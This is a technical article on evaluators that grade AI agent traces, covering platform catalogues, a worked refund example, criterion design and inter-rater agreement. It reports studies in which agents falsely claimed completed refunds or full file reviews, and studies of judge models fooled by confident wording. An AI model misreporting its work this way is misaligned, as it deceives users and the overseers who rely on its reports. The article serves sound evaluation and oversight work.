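# Evaluators for Deployed AI Agents: Their Types, Their Design and How Reviewers Can Check Them

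## What an evaluator is and what it reads

An evaluator is a procedure that reads the record of what an AI agent did and returns a verdict, such as whether the answer was correct, whether the agent called the right tool or whether it followed a policy. Engineers also call it a grader, a scorer or a metric. Companies run evaluators before release to decide whether a new version of an agent is good enough, and after release on real conversations to notice when something goes wrong. People act on the verdict without reading the record, so it matters whether another person given the same record would reach the same verdict.

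### How an agent works through a request

An agent is a language model that uses tools and surrounding software to carry out a request in several steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop that takes inputs and produces outputs. The inputs are the request, the standing instructions and the list of available tools. At each step the model writes some text, which may contain a tool call, meaning a request to a program or service that includes a tool name and arguments. The surrounding software (the "scaffold" or "harness") runs the call and adds the result or error message to what the model reads at the next step. The loop stops when the model gives its final answer or the run hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands.

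OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of a vendor-neutral standard for recording what software does, contains a small example. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a tool named get_weather with the argument "Paris", the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model turns this into a sentence for the user.

A trace is the record of such steps. Under the OpenTelemetry standard, it can include the messages in order, the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the name, arguments and result of each tool call, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and an identifier for the conversation. A session is one whole conversation or job, with all its turns. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses "trace" more narrowly, for a single request and the agent's work on it. In AWS's *Agent details*, a session contains one or more traces, and each trace contains one or more "spans",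 which are individual operations. The wider sense, any record of an agent's steps, is more useful for general discussion.

A trace can be incomplete. OpenTelemetry warns that messages and tool arguments may contain personal data, and it allows software to filter or shorten the messages. AWS's *Understanding input spans* documents a format in which spans carry names, times and identifiers, while separate "events" carry the inputs and outputs. Its sample span for a tool call has start and end times about half a millisecond apart, and no arguments. A reviewer (a person who inspects the record to reach a verdict or check an evaluator's verdict) could learn from such a span that a refund tool ran, but not how much money it sent.

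### What the agent says and what happened

The outcome is the state of the world after the session. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this with a flight-booking agent in its January 2026 guide to agent testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent may end by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

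What an agent says it did often differs from what it actually did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final state with the correct one. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In a little under half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent's closing message announced a completed action, such as a refund of a stated amount. Advani classified the messages by word patterns, and a manual check of 200 agreed with the classification 91.5% of the time. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could inspect the state independently, the share was only 3%. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower share, but one domain with 15 such cases is weak evidence for that.

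When an agent's work leaves no ledger or database to consult, the trace is the only check on the agent's account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that required the agent to review a set of files. For each of 1,140 runs, a program searched the trace for at least one line unique to each file. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent had left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to a full review, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Runs with a false claim missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for runs that read at least part of every file. The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding, so the rates do not carry over to agents in general. Still, an evaluator with only the final message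 could not have told a true claim of full review from a false one.

An agent can also reach the correct outcome but do something wrong along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) divide an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating with the user, and then look for mismatches. They check whether the agent reported the data as it found them, stated the policy correctly, acted within the policy, and did what it told the user it had done. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, they found that 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one of their conditions. GPT-5 made most of those judgments, so the exact range deserves some caution, although Cao and colleagues also reviewed 131 cases by hand.

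### The evaluator as a function

In mathematical terms an evaluator is a function. It takes a trace or an outcome, sometimes together with a reference, and gives back a verdict and, usually, a reason:

evaluator(trace or outcome, reference if there is one) → (verdict, reason)

A reference, or ground truth, is a stored statement of correct behaviour for a test case. It may be an answer, a list of assertions, a sequence of tools or an end state.

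AWS offers almost exactly this function as a service. The call in AWS's *BedrockAgentCore / Client / evaluate* takes the name of an evaluator and the recorded spans of a session. The user may add an expected response, assertions about the session or a list of the tools that the agent should have called. The call returns a number or a label, an explanation, and the names of any reference fields that the evaluator did not use. A user who overlooks the unused fields may wrongly assume that the verdict rests on the expected response they supplied.

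An evaluator's score means little on its own. OpenTelemetry notes that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so its standard has separate fields for the evaluator's name, the score, a readable label and the explanation. A second person reading the result needs all four, as well as the criterion, which is the single statement that the evaluator or reviewer judged true or false or rated on a scale. An example is "The agent verified the customer's identity before it changed the account." A rubric is a set of criteria with rules for scoring them.

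### Code, language models and people

Anthropic sorts graders into three types: code, models and people. A code-based grader is an ordinary program that can compare two strings, look up a record, check a tool call's arguments or count the turns in a conversation. Anthropic rates such graders as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but poor at nuance and brittle when a valid answer takes a form the programmer did not expect. They are reproducible in that the same input always gets the same verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader required 96.124991… and marked down 96.12. The score rose to 95% after repairs to the test and a change to less restrictive software around the model.

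An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score another system's output. It can handle free text and open-ended tasks, and it can check a plain-language assertion such as "Resolution was clearly explained", which string comparison can't do. According to Anthropic, the drawbacks are that the verdict may change between runs, the judge costs more than code, and someone has to calibrate it against human graders.

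Advani's results suggest that judge models are also susceptible to tone. Five judges, none newer than 2025, tried to separate true completions on τ²-bench from false claims of completion. They were more likely to accept a task as complete when the closing language was confident, whether or not the task was complete. No combination of model and prompt scored above an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even when the judge had the full task specification. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, graded the same simulated banking work and gave the same verdict on about 97% of the criteria that needed a model's judgment. But as Rupawalla notes, agreement between judges does not establish that a grade is correct.

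Anthropic calls human graders the "gold standard" and uses them to calibrate LLM judges. But they are slow and expensive, and the work often requires experts. Anthropic also lists disagreement between raters among the drawbacks of human studies. Its test of a good task is that two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, and this test works equally well for a single criterion. A criterion's verifiability is the degree to which reviewers with the same record can reach the same verdict on it with reasonable effort. "The ledger shows a refund of $40" is highly verifiable, provided the reviewers can open the ledger. "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration", one of Anthropic's sample assertions, is probably much less verifiable.

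Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with an LLM judge where code won't work or the task needs flexibility, and with people sparingly, for validation. One test case can use several graders. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, an LLM judge grades empathy and clarity, and other graders check the final state of the ticket and the refund, a list of required tool calls, and a limit of ten turns. The developer decides whether the agent must pass every grader or only reach a weighted total.

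AWS's *Evaluators* describes built-in evaluators, which are LLM judges with a fixed prompt, model and scale. For a custom evaluator, the user chooses the prompt, model and scale or supplies code instead.

### How much of the record, and when

Evaluators of any type differ in how much they read, which limits what they can judge. Strands Agents' *Evaluators*, the documentation of a toolkit for building and testing agents, describes evaluators that read a single response, a single tool call, a single turn (which Strands, like AWS, calls a trace) or a full conversation. An evaluator that reads one tool call can judge whether the tool was appropriate at that point, but has no access to what the customer says two turns later. A session-level evaluator reads the whole conversation and can judge whether the customer's goal was met, but a single score for thirty steps gives little help in finding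 the one that went wrong.

The timing of an evaluation matters mostly because it affects whether the evaluator has a reference answer to compare with. Before release, developers write the test cases and can store the correct behaviour with each one. They can repeat the tests at will, and failures don't harm customers, though Anthropic warns of false confidence when the cases do not resemble real use. Classmethod's review of AWS's service, *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, explains that live traffic has no prepared answers because nobody knows in advance what the next customer will ask. An evaluator can still test a live session against a standing policy or ask an LLM judge whether the reply was helpful, but any failure it finds has already affected a customer.

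### A refund for a kettle

The following case is invented. A customer writes that a kettle has arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The kettle cost $68, in an order totalling $86. Company policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity first and to send any refund above $100 to a person for a decision. The expected tool calls are verify_identity, get_order, process_refund and send_confirmation, in that order. The trace shows this:

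| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify_identity | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | get_order | Kettle $68, order total $86 |
| 3 | get_order | The same again |
| 4 | process_refund, amount $86 | Refund accepted |
| 5 | send_confirmation | Confirmation sent |

The agent then politely writes that the $86 refund for the kettle is done. The ledger does show an $86 refund, but the customer should have received $68.

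Real agents make mistakes of this kind. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents on many benchmarks, found in its logs that agents had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Kirgis and colleagues cite refunds and charges of more than double the correct amount. Rupawalla's banking tasks used much more recent models. In one task, all four models had the right figures but took the same return-processing fees from a customer twice, once by subtracting them from the credit and once as a separate charge. In 23 of the 32 attempts, this left the customer exactly $344.20 short.

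A company could evaluate the kettle session by comparing its tool calls with the expected ones, testing it against each policy rule, checking the ledger, having an LLM judge its helpfulness, or giving a reviewer the whole trace and an hour to read it. Which of these should catch the error?

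## Choosing among built-in and custom evaluators

The mistake in the kettle session is a single argument, the $86 in the call to process_refund. An evaluator can catch it only by comparing that number with the kettle's price, and few ready-made evaluators do. But companies often start with ready-made evaluators because their platform supplies them. Three large catalogues come from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running and monitoring agents; Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications; and the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's toolkit for programming agents.

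### The three catalogues

The lists of built-in evaluators change quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) announced 13 on March 31, and its *class BuiltinEvaluator* describes each in a line. AWS's *Skill evaluators* adds two for skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads when needed, and its *Dataset evaluations* adds three that compare the agent's tool sequence with an expected one. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* describes nine evaluators for agents, and Microsoft has others for text, document retrieval and safety. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* lists 17, including four for cost.

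These are the main entries as of December 2026. A turn is one user message and the agent's work on it. Microsoft's closest term is "response", which means the agent's reply to a query, including any tool calls. The query may contain the earlier conversation. Most AWS evaluators return a number and a label, such as 0.83 and "Very Helpful" in AWS's *Evaluation Quickstart*.

| What is checked | Platform | Evaluator | Level | Reference | Output |
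|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AWS | Goal Success Rate | Session | Optional | Number with label |
| Outcome | Microsoft | Task Completion (preview) | Response | No | Pass or fail |
| Outcome | ADK | multi_turn_task_success_v1 | Session | No | 0 to 1 |
| Answer | AWS | Correctness | Turn | Optional | Number with label |
| Answer | AWS | Faithfulness | Turn | No | Number with label |
| Answer | Microsoft | Groundedness | Response | No | 1 to 5 |
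| Answer | Microsoft | F1, BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | Response | Yes | Overlap score |
| Answer | ADK | response_match_score | Turn | Yes | 0 to 1, by word overlap |
| Answer | ADK | final_response_match_v2 | Turn | Yes | 0 to 1, share of valid turns |
| Answer | ADK | hallucinations_v1 | Sentence | No | 0 to 1, share of acceptable sentences |
| Tool use | AWS | Tool Selection Accuracy, Tool Parameter Accuracy | Tool call | No | A verdict on each call |
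| Tool use | AWS | Skill Selection Accuracy | Tool call | No | Yes (1) or No (0) |
| Tool use | AWS | Trajectory match, in three versions | Session | Yes | Pass or fail |
| Tool use | Microsoft | Tool Call Accuracy | Response | No | 1 to 5, then pass or fail |
| Tool use | Microsoft | Tool Selection, Tool Input Accuracy, Tool Output Utilization, Tool Call Success | Response | No | Pass or fail |
| Tool use | Microsoft | Task Navigation Efficiency | Tool sequence | Yes | Pass or fail, with overlap scores |
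| Tool use | ADK | tool_trajectory_avg_score | Turn | Yes | 0 or 1 per turn, averaged |
| Tool use | ADK | rubric_based_tool_use_quality_v1 | Turn | No, but needs a rubric | 0 to 1 |
| Tool use | ADK | multi_turn_tool_use_quality_v1 | Session | No | 0 to 1 |
| Rules | AWS | Instruction Following | Turn | No | Number with label |
| Rules | AWS | Skill Instruction Following | Tool call, read with the whole session | No | Five steps from 0 to 1 |
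| Rules | Microsoft | Task Adherence (preview) | Response | No | Pass or fail |
| Rules | ADK | rubric_based_multi_turn_trajectory_quality_v1 | Session | No, but needs a rubric | 0 to 1 |
| Conversational quality | AWS | Helpfulness, Coherence, Conciseness, Response Relevance | Turn | No | Number with label |
| Conversational quality | Microsoft | Intent Resolution (preview) | Response | No | 1 to 5, then pass or fail |
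| Conversational quality | ADK | rubric_based_final_response_quality_v1 | Turn | No, but needs a rubric | 0 to 1 |
| Conversational quality | ADK | multi_turn_trajectory_quality_v1 | Session | No | 0 to 1 |
| Safety | AWS | Harmfulness, Stereotyping, Refusal | Turn | No | Number with label |
| Safety | Microsoft | Ten evaluators, including Violence and Prohibited Actions | Response | No | Varies |
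| Safety | ADK | safety_v1 | Turn | No | 0 to 1 |
| Cost | ADK | Tool calls, model calls, tokens, duration | Turn | No | A count or seconds, with no verdict |

None of the outcome evaluators checks the state of the world after the session. They judge only the trace, even when their names suggest more. Microsoft's Task Completion takes only the query and the response, and ADK's multi_turn_task_success_v1 works from the turns of the conversation. If a payment system accepted a refund and then failed to post it, these evaluators could not detect the failure.

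Cost is the category that built-in evaluators cover least. AWS's Conciseness assesses the length of a reply, and Microsoft's Task Navigation Efficiency compares the agent's steps with an expected path, but neither measures cost directly. ADK does, and reports its four cost figures on every test. It doesn't allow users to set a pass mark on these figures, so they are useful mainly for comparing two versions of an agent. ADK suggests reading duration alongside the number of model calls and tokens, because duration also varies with the load on the model's servers.

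### Similar names, different measurements

Three evaluators with similar names would probably give three different results for the tool calls in the kettle session. AWS's Tool Selection Accuracy judges each call separately. It would plausibly mark four of the five calls right, because the agent picked a suitable tool every time except perhaps when it looked up the same order again. Microsoft's Tool Call Accuracy rates the whole response from 1 to 5, based on the choice of tools, their parameters and any redundancy, and then converts the rating into a pass or fail. A judge that treated the wrong amount as a minor flaw might give a 4, which would pass at the threshold of 3 in Microsoft's sample output. ADK's tool_trajectory_avg_score, in its default setting, gives a turn 1 if the calls match the expected list exactly and 0 otherwise. The repeated lookup would bring the kettle session to 0 even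 if the refund had been correct.

The "avg" in the name of ADK's evaluator means that it averages scores over turns, with no partial credit within a turn. A ten-turn conversation with one mismatched turn scores 0.9, whether the agent made a harmless extra lookup in that turn or sent money to the wrong customer. ADK's recommended threshold is 1.0 for anyone who expects every turn to match.

Sequence matches also differ in what they compare. AWS's trajectory evaluators accept a list of expected tool names but no arguments. ADK's exact match compares names, arguments and order. If the test case stores $68 as the correct refund and the agent refunds a different amount, ADK can fail the session, while the AWS evaluator that allows extra calls would pass it.

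The names of task-completion evaluators are also an unreliable guide to what they measure. AWS offers an evaluator called TaskCompletion from DeepEval, an open-source library, and runs it on one turn at a time. AWS's own Goal Success Rate evaluator covers the whole session. If a customer asks for a refund in one message and gives the order number in the next, the task is unfinished after the first turn, but the agent is not at fault. A turn-level evaluator could fail that turn even though the session went well.

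Evaluators that check whether the record supports an answer report their results in different ways. Microsoft's Groundedness rates support from 1 to 5, while its Groundedness Pro, in preview, returns a pass or fail from a separate content-safety service. ADK's hallucinations_v1 splits the reply into sentences and has a judge label each one. The score is the share of sentences labelled "supported" or "not applicable", so adding "not applicable" sentences can raise the score of a reply that contains a false statement. If greetings and good wishes count as not applicable, a reply with one false sentence and four pleasantries scores 0.8, the threshold in ADK's example. With only one pleasantry, it scores 0.5.

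### What the user can change

AWS's built-in evaluators are the least flexible option. Users can't change their models or prompts, according to AWS's *Built-in evaluators*, although AWS continues to revise them. A fixed evaluator saves work and gives teams a common measure, but users can't correct the prompt if its assumptions differ from their policy. Microsoft's LLM-based agent evaluators require the user to name a judge model. ADK lets users choose the model for many of its judges and how many times to run it on each turn. Its examples use five runs and take the majority verdict.

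AWS also has a middle option, the derived evaluator, described in its *Third-party evaluators*. The user runs an existing LLM-based evaluator on a model of their choice, in their own account, and keeps the original prompt, scale and level. A company might do this to keep the same judge model for a year, or to use one it has already tested. But AWS does not validate the chosen model against each metric, so a derived evaluator may score differently from its parent despite having almost the same name. The choice of model can matter a good deal. Microsoft, for example, warns that gpt-4o-mini gives noticeably less reliable scores as a rubric judge than newer models.

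The same AWS page lists evaluators that AWS hosts from two open-source libraries, ten from DeepEval and three from AutoEval. They range from Task Completion and PII Leakage (the exposure of personal information) to Humor. AWS says that it tests and benchmarks its own built-in evaluators, but it says of the third-party ones that "we don't make claims about their quality". Both kinds return results in the same format, so a dashboard could easily show them side by side. Readers of such a dashboard should check the provider's name as well as the score.

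AWS's *Create evaluator* explains how to build a custom LLM judge. The user writes instructions with at least one placeholder, which the service fills with material from the trace, and defines a scale of up to 20 steps. AWS adds a closing instruction that makes the judge write its reason before its score. AWS recommends including one to three examples of human verdicts, and using a two-step scale for users unsure which scale to choose. A custom judge that needs a reference, such as an expected response, can't run on live traffic.

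With custom code, the user controls the whole evaluation. The program receives the recorded spans and must return its result in a set format, within a time limit of at most 300 seconds. AWS lists calling external services as one use of custom code, so the program can query the refund ledger, which the built-in outcome judges do not do.

Microsoft has a further kind of custom judge, the rubric evaluator, and recommends it as the primary measure of an agent's quality even though it is still in preview. In Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, a model can draft the rubric from the agent's instructions, and the user then edits the criteria and their weights. An LLM judge scores each applicable criterion from 1 to 5. Microsoft describes the result as a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 1, and its two worked examples fit this formula, where w is a criterion's weight and s its score:

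overall score = sum of (w × s) ÷ (5 × sum of w)

Under this formula the lowest possible score is 0.2, and the default pass mark of 0.5 requires an average of only 2.5 out of 5. In one example, an agent that is allowed to book restaurant tables for up to eight people books one for twelve. The judge gives low scores on all six criteria, and the session fails with 0.35. But policy enforcement carries only 5 of the 31 points of weight. If a judge gave 1 for policy and 5 for everything else, the same forbidden booking would score 135 ÷ 155, or 0.87, and pass. Raising the pass mark to 0.9 would catch it but would also fail an agent that earned 4 on every criterion, so a rule that allows no exceptions needs its own evaluator.

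Some restrictions apply to the agent's tools. Microsoft advises users to avoid five evaluators if a conversation includes calls to any of seven tools with limited support:

- The evaluators are Tool Call Accuracy, Tool Input Accuracy, Tool Output Utilization, Tool Call Success and Groundedness.
- The tools are Web Search, Code Interpreter, Fabric Data Agent, SharePoint Grounding, Azure AI Search and two Bing tools (Grounding and Custom Search).

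The advice covers the whole conversation, so one search of a SharePoint site for the returns policy would rule out all five. User-defined tools, such as process_refund, have full support.

### From failures to evaluators

For agents in general, Microsoft suggests combining Tool Call Accuracy, Task Adherence, Intent Resolution and content safety evaluators. The kettle session could pass all of them. The agent understood the request, followed both policy rules and wrote nothing harmful, and one wrong amount would not necessarily lower a rating on a five-point scale below the passing threshold. Task Adherence and Intent Resolution are in preview, and Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production use.

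It is safer to start from the failures that people have found in the agent's work:

1. List the failures that reviewers have observed in real sessions, along with any rule whose violation would be serious.
2. For each one, find the record that would reveal it.
3. Pick the narrowest level that contains this record.
4. Use code if someone can state the rule exactly.
5. Otherwise, look for a built-in judge that checks the same thing, and write a custom evaluator if there is none.

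For the refund agent, the list might lead to these choices:

| Failure | Record that reveals it | Level | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund differs from the item's price | Customer's message, order lookup, refund amount | Tool call | Custom code or custom judge |
| Ledger differs from the accepted refund | Ledger, refund amount | Session | Custom code |
| Refund above $100 without a person's decision | Refund amount, record of the decision | Tool call | Custom code |
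| Refund before the identity check | Order and results of tool calls | Tool call | Custom code |
| Same order looked up twice | Names and arguments of tool calls | Turn | Custom code |
| Reply leaves the customer confused | Conversation and final message | Turn | Built-in Helpfulness |

The company needs to find the record before choosing an evaluator because the record may not exist. If the trace leaves out tool arguments, as AWS's sample span did, no evaluator that reads the trace can check the refund amount until the company fixes its logging. Missing data can also be mistaken for success. AWS's skill evaluators return no result when a trace lacks the signs of a loaded skill, so a dashboard that counts only failures would show zero. In the kettle session, the evidence of the error is the mismatch between the $86 refund and the order lookup. The agent's closing message is little help because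 it reports the refund accurately.

The narrowest level makes a failure easier to locate, but it can leave out evidence. A custom judge at AWS's tool-call level receives only the earlier conversation and tool calls. It can check the refund amount, because the order lookup comes first, but not whether the agent sent a confirmation afterwards. Skill Instruction Following gives its judge the entire session because an agent may carry out a skill's steps at any later point. Narrow levels can also cost more with an LLM judge, which would run five times on the kettle session at the tool-call level and once at the session level.

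Code is the natural choice for checking the $100 limit and the order of the identity check. In a test, it can also compare the refund with the stored expected amount of $68. Strands Agents supplies ready-made code checks, including ToolCalled and StateEquals. ToolCalled would pass the kettle session because the refund tool ran. StateEquals suits a test whose expected end state is a $68 refund.

On live traffic nobody has stored the $68, so the program needs a way to identify the item the customer meant. If process_refund took an item number as an argument, the program could look up the price, but in this trace only the customer's message shows that the item was the kettle. The company could instead flag every refund that equals the total of an order with several items. This would catch the kettle session, but it would also flag refunds to customers who properly returned everything.

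Microsoft's Tool Input Accuracy is the closest of the built-in judges. It requires every parameter to meet six conditions, including a basis in the record and an appropriate value. The $86 is in the record as the order total, so the verdict depends on whether the judge flags the value as inappropriate. AWS's Tool Parameter Accuracy fits less well, because AWS defines it by the parameters the agent extracts from the user's queries, and this amount came from the order.

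The company would do better to write a custom judge with one criterion: "The refund equals the price of the item that the customer reported as damaged." This judge needs no stored answer, so it can run on live sessions. One of AWS's sample judges has a third verdict, INCONCLUSIVE, for sessions with too little information, and the company could add that verdict for traces that lack the item's price. The criterion still doesn't settle some cases, such as when a customer paid a discounted price, or reports two damaged items and wants to keep one.

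## Writing criteria that two reviewers would judge alike

The criterion "The refund equals the price of the item that the customer reported as damaged" is ambiguous if the item was on sale. One reviewer might compare the refund with the list price and another with what the customer paid, and they would reach opposite verdicts on the same trace. The criterion would then fail Anthropic's test that two experts should agree. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics also lead to inconsistent judgments from LLM judges. Finding such gaps takes much less work while writing a criterion than after an evaluator has produced thousands of verdicts.

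### What makes a criterion checkable

A criterion should cover only one thing. "The agent verified the customer's identity and refunded the right amount" is half true of the kettle session, so one reviewer may fail the session while another passes it as close enough. If both fail it, the verdict still doesn't show which half went wrong. AWS also advises giving each evaluator a distinct scope, with no gaps between them. If two criteria overlap, one mistake can count twice.

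The record given to reviewers has to contain the evidence they need to judge the criterion. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people label 120 customer-service sessions from τ²-bench. For each session, they received the policy, the full conversation, and the tool calls that changed data, with their results. An audit found that the software had cut some tool results short, so Im regenerated all the material. A reviewer who sees only the first half of an order lookup may miss an item's price.

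Physicians' judgments give some idea of how much missing information affects agreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on AI answers to health questions. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when it had no such problems. When medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, about the same as for clear questions.

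The criterion must also state what separates a pass from a fail. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), an article on testing coding agents, gives "The code should use proper error handling" as an example of a bad criterion, because reviewers have no shared definition of "proper". The article's better version describes the required behaviour, which is that the code handles network errors separately from application errors, retries after network errors with growing delays, and passes application errors on with their original error code.

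Reviewers can differ widely when a criterion doesn't state the boundary between passing and failing. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five people rated 30 outputs on whether the agent had kept to its scope. One marked a single output "Below Target" and another marked 13, mostly because they read the rubric differently. A single word can be enough to cause a disagreement. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which agents were told to reach a certain score but the grading required them to exceed it. A refund of exactly $100 needs no approval under a rule for refunds "above $100", but it does if the rule says "$100 or more". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends borderline examples for this reason, along with a statement of what reviewers should ignore.

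Reviewers may also lack the knowledge needed to apply a criterion. Microsoft describes teams that test whether a coding agent can use their software development kit (SDK), a package of code for building on a company's product. A judge model is given the criterion "uses the SDK correctly". If the coding model's knowledge of the SDK is incomplete, the judge model probably has the same gaps, so it passes code that doesn't work. Microsoft recommends defining correct use in the pass and fail conditions, and also building and running the code.

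A human reviewer from another department may not know the company's refund rules either. But attaching the whole policy may not help. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full policy, it marked as failures 40 of the 55 sessions that the human reviewers considered correct, up from 11 without the policy. Putting the one rule that applies into the criterion is probably better.

A reviewer with too little evidence should be able to answer "cannot tell", since otherwise two reviewers may guess differently. Anthropic recommends offering LLM judges the answer "Unknown" for the same reason. Microsoft has a separate verdict, "skipped", for a criterion that does not apply. Reviewers should keep "cannot tell" and "skipped" separate. For example, a criterion about the refund amount does not apply if the agent rightly refused the refund, but it does apply if the log lost the amount. In that second case nobody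 can judge the criterion, and somebody needs to repair the log. Microsoft warns that frequent skipping leaves too little data, and it reserves "skipped" for cases where a verdict would be meaningless, not just difficult.

Finally, checking should take far less work than doing the task again. Comparing $86 with $68 takes seconds. To check "The agent found the cheapest flight", a reviewer would have to repeat the search, and the prices may have changed. Busy reviewers will take different shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's summary. The author could instead write: "The agent searched all three airlines for the requested date and booked the lowest fare in the results." Reviewers can quickly check this against the trace, although meeting it doesn't guarantee that the flight was the cheapest. Similarly, Smyth and colleagues' check for unread files could show that an agent had opened a file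 but not that it had understood it.

### Rewriting "the agent handled the refund well"

"The agent handled the refund well" has almost none of these properties. The company could replace it with five criteria, and reviewers would answer "cannot tell" whenever the evidence is missing:

| Criterion | Evidence | Does not apply if | Kettle session |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confirmed the customer's identity before its first call to process_refund | Order and results of tool calls | There was no refund | Pass |
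| The refund equals what the customer paid, after discounts, for the damaged items that they wanted to return | Customer's messages, order lookup, refund amount | There was no refund | Fail ($86, not $68) |
| A person approved the refund before the agent sent it | Record of the decision, time of the refund | The refund was $100 or less, or there was none | Does not apply |
| The ledger shows exactly one refund for this request, equal to the amount in the tool call | Ledger, tool call | There was no refund | Pass |
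| The agent's closing message gives the same refund amount as the ledger | Closing message, ledger | There was no refund | Pass |

The new wording of the amount criterion settles the cases of the kettle on sale and the customer with two damaged items who wants to keep one. It doesn't settle whether the company refunds delivery charges, which someone responsible for the policy would have to decide. According to the "does not apply" column, none of the five criteria applies when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, so the session would show no failures. The company needs another criterion for refusals.

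The rewriting also loses some of what "handled well" meant. The five criteria don't cover the agent's tone, the needless second lookup or whether the customer would have preferred a new kettle. More seriously, they leave out anything that their author did not foresee. Suppose the customer mentions that the kettle gave them an electric shock. An agent that ignores this and refunds exactly $68 would pass every criterion that applies, but an experienced reviewer applying the vague criterion would probably fail it.

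Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured this kind of loss. They had Claude models grade security reports on invented cloud systems, using yes-or-no checks. One set of checks included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system's inventory. With this question, the judge caught every report that left out a weakness the check writer hadn't planned for. When Claude Opus revised the checks, it deleted the open question in nearly every case, once calling it "the vague completeness check". With the revised checks, the judge caught only 8% to 25% of those reports.

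The open question worked because the judge had an inventory to compare the report with. The company could add a similar criterion for refunds: "The agent responded to every request and every report of danger in the customer's messages." Reviewers will probably agree on this criterion less often than on the refund amount, but they only have to search the customer's messages to check it.

More criteria also mean more chances for a wrong verdict. Asgari and colleagues note that if a session must pass every criterion and errors are independent, ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct work will together pass only about 60% of it (0.95¹⁰). Five such checks would pass about 77%.

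### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to test a criterion is to have two people judge the same traces without seeing each other's verdicts. The share of identical verdicts, called raw agreement, can be high by chance when most traces pass. Two reviewers who each passed 80% of traces at random would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each reviewer passes a trace, then:

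κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common convention calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect".

The following numbers are invented. Two reviewers apply the amount criterion to 100 traces, first with the word "price" and then with "what the customer paid, after discounts":

| Wording | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Agreement | κ |
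|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 0.38 |
| After | 74 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 92% | 0.77 |

Before the rewording, A passes 82 traces and B passes 78. By chance, both would pass 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.640 of the traces and both would fail 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.040, which gives a p_e of 0.679 when the products are added before rounding. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.679) ÷ (1 − 0.679), or 0.38. After the rewording, A passes 79 and B passes 77, so p_e is 0.657 and kappa is 0.77.

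Before the rewording, the reviewers agreed on only 10 of the 30 traces that at least one of them failed. Afterwards they agreed on 18 of 26. For a company that wants to find bad refunds, agreement on these traces matters more than agreement on the many good ones.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. If the reviewers had agreed on 40 passes and 40 failures, and disagreed on the same 12 and 8 cases, raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.60. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this the kappa paradox. Some researchers therefore add a second statistic, Gwet's AC₁, which uses the same formula but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two reviewers' pass rates. For the original wording, AC₁ would be 0.71, almost twice the kappa. Since the two statistics can differ so much, it is best to publish the four counts behind them as well.

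### How often experts agree

Two recent studies found fairly high agreement. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers applied yes-or-no criteria to AI answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, making 200 decisions each. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), an annotator with 14 years of computer-science experience practised on a separate set and then classified 150 failures of AI agents reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The researchers compared these labels with the original ones. Im's two reviewers agreed less well, and answered three separate questions about each session:

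| Study | What people judged | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | Whether an exam answer met a criterion | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Source of a failure | Not reported | 0.71 |
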